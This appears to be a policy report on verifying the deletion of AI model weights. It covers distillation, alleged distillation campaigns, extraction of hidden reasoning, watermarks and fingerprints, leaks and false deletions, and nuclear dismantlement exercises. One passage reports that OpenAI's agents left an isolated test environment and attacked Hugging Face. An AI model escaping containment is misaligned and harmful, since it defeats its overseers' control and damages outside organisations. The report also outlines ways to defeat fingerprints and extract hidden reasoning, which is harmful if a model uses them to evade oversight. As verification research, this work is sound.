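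| Test | R1, 671 billion parameters | Student, 32 billion | Student, 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 79.8% | 72.6% | 28.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 62.1% | 33.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 65.9% | 57.2% | 16.9% |

The larger student reached 87% to 91% of R1's scores with about a twentieth of the parameters. But both students started as Qwen models from Alibaba that were already quite capable, so distillation accounts for only part of those scores.

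A much smaller set of examples can be enough for a narrow skill. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which costs less than $50 at ordinary rental prices. Out of 30 competition problems, the Qwen model solved 8 before training and 17 afterwards, compared with 18 for the Gemini model. This closed nine-tenths of the gap, though two of the nine extra solutions came from making the Qwen model think for longer. The test is also so short that each problem accounts for a tenth of the gap.

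Weaker student models learn less from a teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. On the harder MATH test it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the reasoning.

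Much of the large rise on GSM8K may have come from the student learning to present its answers in the format the test requires. The student scored below 1% before training, while Meta reports 77.7% for its own chat version of the same model. This gap suggests that the untrained student could not present its answers that way.

All of these tests cover subjects with easily checked answers, and nobody has shown that a student can recover everything a frontier model does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer has and how much computing power it can use. In the running example, the state could save outputs for months before the deletion date. It would then need a strong model to train on them, and a treaty that covered all of its best models would leave it only weaker ones.

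### Whether hiding the reasoning helps

Many developers show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full version, partly to make distillation harder. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much hiding the reasoning affects the distillation of hacking skills. The company trained two copies of the same pretrained student model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees.

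After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better than the other student, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills.

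When a model's reasoning is hidden, a distiller can also train a student on reasoning invented to fit the model's answers. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a separate model wrote plausible reasoning to fit the visible answers of GPT-5.6 Luna. A student trained on these reconstructions scored 8.9 percentage points higher on GSM8K, and 6.4 points higher on a 500-question version of MATH, than one trained on the answers alone.

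Hidden reasoning can also be exposed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint reported in October 2026 that it had recovered raw reasoning from OpenAI's models through a flaw that has since been fixed. Xint did not report training a model on that reasoning.

### What developers have alleged

American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a very large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published larger figures in September. The table combines the February figures with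 the September ones reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
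| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million in June and July |

The traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

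US agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, but both American models came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

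Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In September OpenAI alleged that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of an attempt to extract hidden reasoning, which involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

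Academic researchers gave Kimi K3 and several other open models the opening words of a closed model's hidden reasoning on 90 questions, then examined how each one continued. Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and an American model called Inkling showed no such resemblance to Claude. The researchers nevertheless wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

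### How much the alleged campaigns were worth

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned from them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges alleged in February amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times larger than the R1 set, though the paper concludes that even a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's own share was far below a third. If its exchanges were of average length, they came to between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 set.

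CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it didn't work. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert is more doubtful about one of the alleged methods, in which the stronger model grades the student model's attempts during training. He thinks this grading is messy, doesn't produce a very large improvement, and would cost too much with the most expensive models.

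Settling the question would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the companies' data. Computing power also limits anyone training a student model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

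For a pledge of non-transfer, how the data left matters as much as its value. At two bytes per token, Lambert's estimate is 300 to 800 gigabytes, about the size of a large weights file. If the allegations are true, all of this data left as genuine answers to apparent customers. A check that recomputes answers would have found nothing wrong, and the developer could still have truthfully stated that no copy of its weights had left its premises.

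### Training the model again

A state that kept its data and code can also repeat the training run. For an ordinary language model that uses all its parameters for every token, the computing required is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the running example's model has 500 billion parameters and the state trained it on 10 trillion tokens, C is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip in a large training run might manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need 87 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $42 million. The result would not be the same file, because random choices and rounding differ from run to run, but it should have similar abilities.

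The state would also not have to pay again for failed experiments, because its engineers now know which design works. No deletion procedure can remove that knowledge.

The cost falls over time as researchers find more efficient methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every h months, the requirement after m months is

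C × 2^(−m/h).

The original run in this example used thirty times the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, such a model could be trained within the limit after a little more than three years. With a halving time of five months it would take two years, and with fourteen months nearly six.

These dates assume that past progress continues, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the gains it can explain to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind present language models. The benefit of that switch grew with the amount of computing used. Small secret projects may therefore gain less than average from new methods, and a halt that restricted research would slow progress further.

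Verified deletion removes the original model, but its owner still has several ways to build a similar one. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing a full retraining run, but distillation is easier to hide, so a treaty should forbid the parties to stockpile the model's outputs for distillation before the deletion date. Inspectors could look for such a stockpile by comparing the serving machines' logs with the number of real users, though some of the saved text might fit on a single memory card.

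### Marks in the weights

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) divides tests for recognising a copy into those that use watermarks, which an owner plants in a model before release, and those that use fingerprints, which rely on traits the model already has. A good fingerprint has to survive changes to the model and be absent from unrelated models.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark for tracing stolen weights. They planted a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where that copy was stored. In the basic method for writing a single bit, the owner selects R weights and secretly assigns each one a plus or minus sign. To write a 1, the owner changes each weight by a small amount γ in the direction of its assigned sign, and to write a 0, in the opposite direction.

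To read the bit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign and adds the results. The original values largely cancel, leaving a random remainder of about σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The planted changes add in the same direction and contribute Rγ. Brown and colleagues chose γ = 6σ/√R, which makes the signal 6σ√R, six times the typical remainder. With a million weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of σ.

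After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code restored the label perfectly. That code can repair only about seven errors in its 511 bits, or 1.4%, so the real error rate was presumably well below 3%.

That was a mild test, since the same researchers used at least forty times as many tokens to repair their compressed models. Brown and colleagues also say that they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which a thief who knew about it would make.

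In the running example, each declared copy could carry its own label, which would show which site the copy came from if it were found abroad. But the state could remove a label it had inserted itself, or keep a copy made before the labelling. The two sides would therefore have to control the labelling jointly when the weights were first saved, with neither knowing the whole pattern.

Fingerprints need no such preparation. Their main difficulty is that someone can rearrange a model's numbers without changing what it does. For example, a model decides which earlier words to pay attention to by using two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, through their product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix O, a cheat can substitute

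W_Q′ = O^(−T)W_Q and W_K′ = OW_K.

Every number in the two tables may then be different, but the matrices O cancel in the product, so the model is unaffected. An inspector can therefore compare the products instead of the individual weights. The singular values of each product, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, also stay the same.

*SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and the related eigenvalues. In one experiment, attackers trained Llama2-7B specifically to change its fingerprint, but the fingerprint was still close to the original when the model's performance had seriously declined. Attempts to make Llama imitate the fingerprint of an unrelated Qwen model also damaged its performance much more than they changed its fingerprint, which makes it harder to frame an innocent party.

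*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* warns that long continued training, or removing whole parts of a network, can change the weights too much for a weight-based test to recognise a copy. A distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher, so such a test may have nothing to match.

### Marks in behaviour

If the rival can only send questions to a suspect model, it has to look for recognisable answers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for odd prompts that make a model consistently prefer one token to another. They choose prompts that produce the same preference in modified versions of the model but not in unrelated models.

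Suppose the rival has 100 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 50% chance of showing the expected preference on each. If the suspect shows it on 80, the probability of at least that many matches by chance is less than one in a billion. This assumes that the prompts are independent and that unrelated models choose at random. If many models had learned the same habits from the same public web pages, the true probability would be much higher.

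Another method recognises copies by the internal pattern a model shows when it refuses dangerous requests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this pattern stays similar after quantization, fine-tuning, adding adapters and even merging with another model. The fingerprint is vulnerable to changes that disable the refusals. A state that secretly kept a model to help design weapons would probably disable them anyway, which might also remove the fingerprint.

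Some marks planted in a model's behaviour pass to student models trained on its outputs. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to answer questions on a chosen subject in a distinctive way. When the researchers distilled a marked model with three billion parameters, they could identify the student even when only 5% of its training examples concerned that subject. Five competing methods failed in every distillation test. In a treaty, such a mark could benefit the rival, but the model's owner would have to accept it in advance and could avoid the marked subject when collecting outputs.

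A rival that screens many models should also expect false matches. If a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand, running it on 50,000 public models will produce about 50 false matches. The rival would do better to use the test on suspects found by other means.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to agree on whether one model was built from another. At the end of June, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

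The group HonestAGI measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention tables, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean that they had exactly the same shape.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. Someone replying on GitHub applied the same method to other pairs of models from different companies and reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87. If those figures are right, a high correlation is normal for this test, and 0.927 is much less remarkable than it looks. In another anonymous post, a writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that the team had passed off other companies' models as its own.

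None of this settled the matter, even though anyone could download both sets of weights. HonestAGI had chosen its own test when it was already suspicious. Parties to a treaty could avoid part of this argument by agreeing in advance on the test and the score that counts as a match, and by trying the test on many pairs of models whose history they know.

### From a match to a violation

A rival in the running example would usually know much less than HonestAGI did. It might be able to query a suspect model through a public service, but it could not read the weights unless the owner allowed it or a spy obtained them. It would also need something to compare the suspect model with after the original was deleted, so inspectors could first record the original's answers to a set of fingerprint prompts, and sealed hardware could calculate a fingerprint from its weights. The prompts would have to stay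 secret, because a state that knew them could train a hidden copy to answer differently.

A fingerprint can identify a copy only if someone runs the copy where the rival can access it. It cannot detect a copy on a drive that stays in the official's safe, and a secret military laboratory may never give the rival access to a copy it runs.

Even a very strong match proves only that two models are related. Both may descend from the same published model, as thousands do from Llama and Qwen. Some methods try to reconstruct the order of descent. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes one, MoTHer, that infers a family tree of fine-tuned models from their weights. Such a tree can suggest which model came first, but it does not record who gave a file to whom.

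If the rival found a descendant of the deleted model in an ally's laboratory, the state could still blame theft. A watermark that labels each copy differently could narrow the search to one site and one date. The inspectors would still need access logs and witnesses to determine whether somebody broke into that site or an official handed over the drive.

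## Recorded leaks and false deletions

People have already leaked model weights, and have also certified deletions that never happened. The few public cases show what kind of evidence settled each one and how long it took to appear, though in most of them somebody wanted the truth to come out.

### Weights that authorised recipients passed on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to approved researchers case by case under a research licence. VentureBeat reported that the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, about a week later. They spread over BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down and nobody could count the copies any longer.

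Two US senators wrote to Meta that June, and the Office of Senator Josh Hawley published their letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them and what it had done to track the copies since. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta's safeguards were so slight that it should have known the model would spread. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

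The senators accused Meta of carelessness, but the same facts would fit a company that secretly wanted its model to spread. The public copy proved that the weights had left Meta's control without showing whether Meta had intended it.

The second leak came through a customer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French developer, and VentureBeat reports that some suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose. On 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but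 didn't demand the model's removal.

Outsiders had only circumstantial evidence of where miqu came from until Mensch told them. A hash would have been little use because the leaked file was a quantized copy, and somebody had already converted it back to a higher-precision format. Mensch also said Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2, so a fingerprint might have matched other Llama 2 models too. He did not say whether the watermark had helped identify the customer. Mistral had little reason to hide the truth about an old model, but a state that had given its weights to an ally would have strong reason to deny it.

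Nobody has published the date the employee took the file. Mensch wrote that the main training finished the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the copy could have been outside the customer's control for up to four months before anyone posted it. If the employee had kept it on a drive at home, Mistral might never have found out.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

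As of early October 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a frontier model in 2025 or 2026. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of any model's weights are known. American developers have alleged distillation, which does not transfer the weights.

The companies' silence would be better evidence if they had to report thefts and someone were checking. In April this year, US senators wrote to nine companies to ask whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats they detected, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Alper reports that at the end of September Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked five developers for data on every known attempt by China or other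 hostile actors to access their weights. Lawmakers would not have needed to send these letters if the government already received this information routinely.

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes a July House hearing at which former officials said that American counterintelligence had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed the years in which counterterrorism drew resources away. Several of the witnesses work on security policy and were arguing for more security spending, but they had no obvious reason to invent the shortfall.

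A theft becomes public only if the owner or somebody else notices and discloses it. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a theft at 20%, as in the earlier example of a clean incident record. If the owner would notice 30% of thefts and disclose half of those, the public would hear of only 15% of thefts. Hearing nothing would then lower the rival's estimate from 20% to about 17.5%, compared with about 15% if the owner disclosed every theft it noticed.

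Developers treat theft as a real danger. Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month, partly to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*, which cites Channel NewsAsia's account of the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Such a long delay is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a press release, but it doesn't show whether anyone had stolen an earlier model.

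### Access without the weights

In some reported leaks, people used a model without permission but never had its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited access to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using it since the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

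None of these accounts describes anyone copying the weights, although that headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic could therefore cut the users off and leave them with no copy of the model to run.

According to The Next Web, the users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. This was strong evidence that they had access, and it took little effort to provide. Anthropic had the harder task of showing that nothing worse had happened. It said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access reached beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems. This may well be correct, but the statement's value depends on how much Anthropic's logs would have shown if the access had gone further.

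According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the users tried to stay unnoticed by keeping to simple tasks such as building websites. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, and others might have failed where someone with a contractor's access succeeded.

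Even heavy misuse can blend into normal traffic. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at once, although the theft left a record of every request. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that METR attributed this to its own normally high token use and the lack of a spending limit on the key.

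Owners can also be slow to learn what their own systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July (TechCentral.ie, 2026), about nine days after the attack began. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

### Cambridge Analytica's assurances

The best-known false deletion concerns personal data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a quiz app to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook began demanding that the data be destroyed after Harry Davies reported the collection in the Guardian in December 2015.

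Cambridge Analytica told Facebook in January 2016 that it had deleted the data. Facebook said in March 2018 that the firm, Kogan and a former employee, Christopher Wylie, had all certified that they had destroyed it. Wylie told the Observer that Facebook had asked him only to tick a box on a form and post it back, and had done nothing to check.

On 17 March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times published Wylie's account. The Times reported that its journalists had seen a set of the raw data, and that another former employee had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes of it on the firm's servers. The employee's memory could be mistaken, but if the data the journalists saw was genuine, at least one copy had survived somewhere, which is enough to refute a claim that none remained.

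Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, then obtained a warrant and searched the firm's London offices within a week. It examined about 700 terabytes of data and reported its conclusions in October 2020, more than two years later. Investigators in the running example would face a similar volume, enough to hold about 700 copies of the model.

Deletion certificates that nobody checks can fail even against a careless cheat. Facebook could have asked for an inspection in 2016. Cambridge Analytica would have chosen which servers to show, so the inspection could have missed a hidden copy, like the drive in the official's safe. But the firm reportedly still had the data on servers in ordinary use two years later, so even a modest inspection might have found it.

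### The Guardian's drives

The Guardian's destruction of its computers in 2013 had the opposite fault. The newspaper held files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken from the agency. British officials demanded that the newspaper return or destroy the files and threatened legal action. On 20 July, Guardian staff cut up the hard drives and memory chips with angle grinders and drills in the basement of their London office, while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched.

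Alan Rusbridger, then the paper's editor, described this in a column a month later. He had already told the officials that copies existed abroad and that the reporting would continue from outside Britain, so everyone in the basement knew that the files would survive.

Expert witnesses and equipment reduced to fragments made this about as good as verification of the devices' destruction can be. It may also have helped the government, whose officials had said they feared that foreign spies would steal the files from the newspaper's building. But copies of the files remained elsewhere, and Rusbridger never claimed otherwise. A state that kept copies could stage the same destruction and claim that it had deleted the files entirely.

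### How the truth came out

The table compares these cases by who revealed the facts and how long that took.

| Case | Who revealed it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA's weights | Whoever posted them | About a week after Meta's announcement |
| miqu | Whoever posted it, then Mistral's chief executive | Three days from posting to confirmation; unknown since the copying |
| Use of Claude Mythos | An unnamed source and the users themselves | Less than three weeks |
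| Cambridge Analytica's data | Former employees, through journalists | 26 months after the firm's first assurance |
| The Guardian's files | The editor | None for the officials; a month for the public |

None of these discoveries began with an inspection. They came soonest when the people responsible wanted an audience. Cambridge Analytica wanted secrecy, and more than two years passed before employees exposed it, even though the Guardian had already named the firm and Facebook knew which data to ask about.

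A whistleblower can take inspectors straight to a hidden copy. But her testimony may be false or part of a rival's propaganda, so the parties would want a way to check it. If she can produce the file, inspectors could compare its hash with the one the state registered before the deletion, or use a fingerprint test if somebody has altered the file. A match would not show whether the state kept the copy or a thief stole it.

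Fear keeps many potential witnesses quiet. Bloomberg's source on Mythos asked for anonymity because of possible reprisals, even though the case involved a private company in a country with a free press. An engineer who exposed a state's secret model could face prison, and so could her family. A treaty could offer witnesses asylum and a confidential way to contact inspectors. If nobody came forward, a rival state would still learn little, because the silence could mean that the state had complied, that only two loyal people knew the secret, or that workers were too frightened to speak.

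### The cases nobody has found

A table like this one can include only discovered cases. If there have been N leaks and each has a chance d of becoming known, the expected number of known leaks is dN. Two known leaks would suggest about ten in all if d were 20%, and about a hundred if it were 2%. Nobody knows d for model weights, so the total can't be determined from the number of known leaks. Similarly, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred. If there had been ten independent thefts, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, the probability that none would have become public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

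The known leaks are also a poor guide to the unknown ones. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because somebody published the files. An intelligence service would keep stolen weights secret, and a state hiding its own model would do the same.

Recorded delays are also misleading, because they leave out leaks that have not yet surfaced. Suppose half of all hidden copies come to light within a month and the other half after five years. Someone who looked back after two years would find only the first half and conclude that hidden copies usually surface within a month. A treaty's inspectors therefore could not treat a first year with no sign of a hidden copy as proof that the deletion was genuine, even if every violation in their records had come to light in less than a year.

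Further investigation can increase the number of known incidents. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and has since notified dozens of outside organisations that its models may have affected, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*. A similar review might miss a secret copy of the weights, because the copying might have left no log.

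## Exercises in verifying nuclear warhead dismantlement

A treaty can't rely on leaks and whistleblowers to turn up when inspectors need them. For nuclear weapons, governments have spent decades developing a more orderly procedure, in which inspectors track a warhead while its owner takes it apart. The owner has to show that the warhead is genuine, and then that it no longer exists, without revealing its secrets. A state that deletes its model weights in front of a rival faces much the same task.

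### The inspector's problem

Suppose a state says that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. An inspector could check by opening the container and examining the parts, but she would learn how to build a warhead. The state wants to protect its design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Persbo and Bjorningstad therefore call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand".

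The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* describes how a state might cheat with a single warhead. The state could present a dummy, or show the inspector parts that came from somewhere else. If the inspector can't weigh the plutonium or uranium, the state could also keep some of it.

Negotiators have so far avoided having to verify warheads by limiting missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count easily, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) estimates that nuclear powers have destroyed about 60,000 warheads, but foreign inspectors have not yet followed one through dismantlement under a treaty. In a 1989 experiment in the Black Sea, scientists measured the radiation from a real Soviet warhead.

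### From warhead to monitored store

The procedure that researchers have rehearsed has five main parts:

1. **Authentication.** Inspectors measure the closed container to check that it holds a warhead of the declared type.
2. **Tags and seals.** They give the container a mark that nobody can copy and a seal that nobody can open unnoticed.
3. **Custody.** Cameras, seals and escorts keep track of the container whenever it moves or waits.
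4. **Dismantlement.** Inspectors search an empty room for radioactive material and seal its other exits. The owner's technicians then take the warhead apart inside, out of the inspectors' sight. Afterwards the inspectors measure every container that comes out and search the room again.
5. **Monitored storage.** The plutonium or uranium goes into a sealed store, where inspectors can check it for as long as the treaty lasts.

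### Attributes, templates and the information barrier

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, compares two ways to authenticate a warhead through the wall of its container. In one, the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The owner then knows which forms of cheating will pass. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms and the warhead contains 4, the owner can remove half the plutonium and still pass the test.

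In the template method, inspectors record a detailed radiation pattern from a reference warhead and compare every other warhead with it. They can then detect missing material and tell one type of warhead from another. But the pattern is secret, and the comparison is useless if the reference warhead is fake.

Both methods normally need an information barrier, which is equipment that measures the secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed kind of answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes one that the two countries built together. A detector records gamma rays from the container, and a small computer compares their energies with those of the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means it is absent or insufficient. The computer then deletes the data.

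The owner fears that such a box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green. Britain and Norway therefore built theirs from simple, interchangeable modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the owner to swap any module, and can take the removed one away to examine. Afterwards, she can examine everything except the module that processed the data.

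The first version looked only for cobalt-60, a substitute that reveals no weapons secrets. In 2012 the partners tested a later version on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). This version checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold, and engineers had to improve its accuracy after the test. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners were still working out how to interpret a green light from an unknown object in the field.

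### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA made the most official attempt to apply these ideas. From 1996 they worked on a system that would let the IAEA monitor warheads or their components, and held 98 joint events over six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract. They chose the attribute method, and Glaser and colleagues note that the system confirmed only that plutonium was present, that it met a minimum mass and that its isotopic composition was within set limits.

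The parties also negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001. The initiative ended in 2002 and neither country put the system into use, but Rockwood argues that the model could still serve as a basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear powers.

### The UK–Norway exercises

In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling an imaginary bomb called Odin. They swapped roles to avoid spreading secrets, so Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

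The inspectors mixed glitter into glue and put it on each seal. The glitter settled in a random pattern that the hosts could not reproduce, and the inspectors later compared photographs of it to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. They used the information barrier four times, and it showed a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process.

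None of their methods, however, could confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb in the first place. Arms-control specialists call this the initialization problem. Documents about the bomb's history helped a little, but the hosts had supplied them. The two governments concluded that inspectors "can only confirm what has been declared".

The exercise also exposed practical weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had covered secret tools with sheets, which could also have hidden a shielded container for stolen material. At times the hosts were so short of staff that inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

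In a later exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, Norwegians acted as the inspectors. The hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They did not provide building plans or explain how the container was made. The inspectors could not work out how someone might smuggle material out, and left without a suitable strategy for later inspections. A state that refused to give a rival the floor plan and network diagram of its data centre would leave inspectors in the same position.

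Britain and the United States ran a joint exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process.

### An inspection that failed

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) began in December 2014 and by 2024 had 30 member countries plus the European Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024). After an early walkthrough, IPNDV concluded that multinational monitoring of dismantlement should be possible, though tough challenges remained. France and Germany then organised practical exercises for the partnership at a research centre in Jülich.

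The second of these, in April 2022, ended with the inspectors refusing to confirm the dismantlement. The organisers' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* traces the failure to a few minutes on the fourth day. The container holding the plutonium substitute was to be sealed in the same room immediately after the notional dismantlement. The hosts mistakenly thought they needed equipment from another room and proposed moving the open container there. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader.

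Nobody had searched the second room for radioactive material or hiding places. For part of the time, only one inspector was with the container. One of the two cameras froze. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and technicians replaced it with one that nobody had declared authentic. A host also leaned over the open container. The hosts were confident that nobody could have removed anything, but the inspectors could not rule out a removal.

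The inspectors had a device that could record an object's radiation template and later show whether the object was still the same. They used it on the sealed container after the incident. Nobody had made a template of the separated material before the move, so the device could only record what the container held by then.

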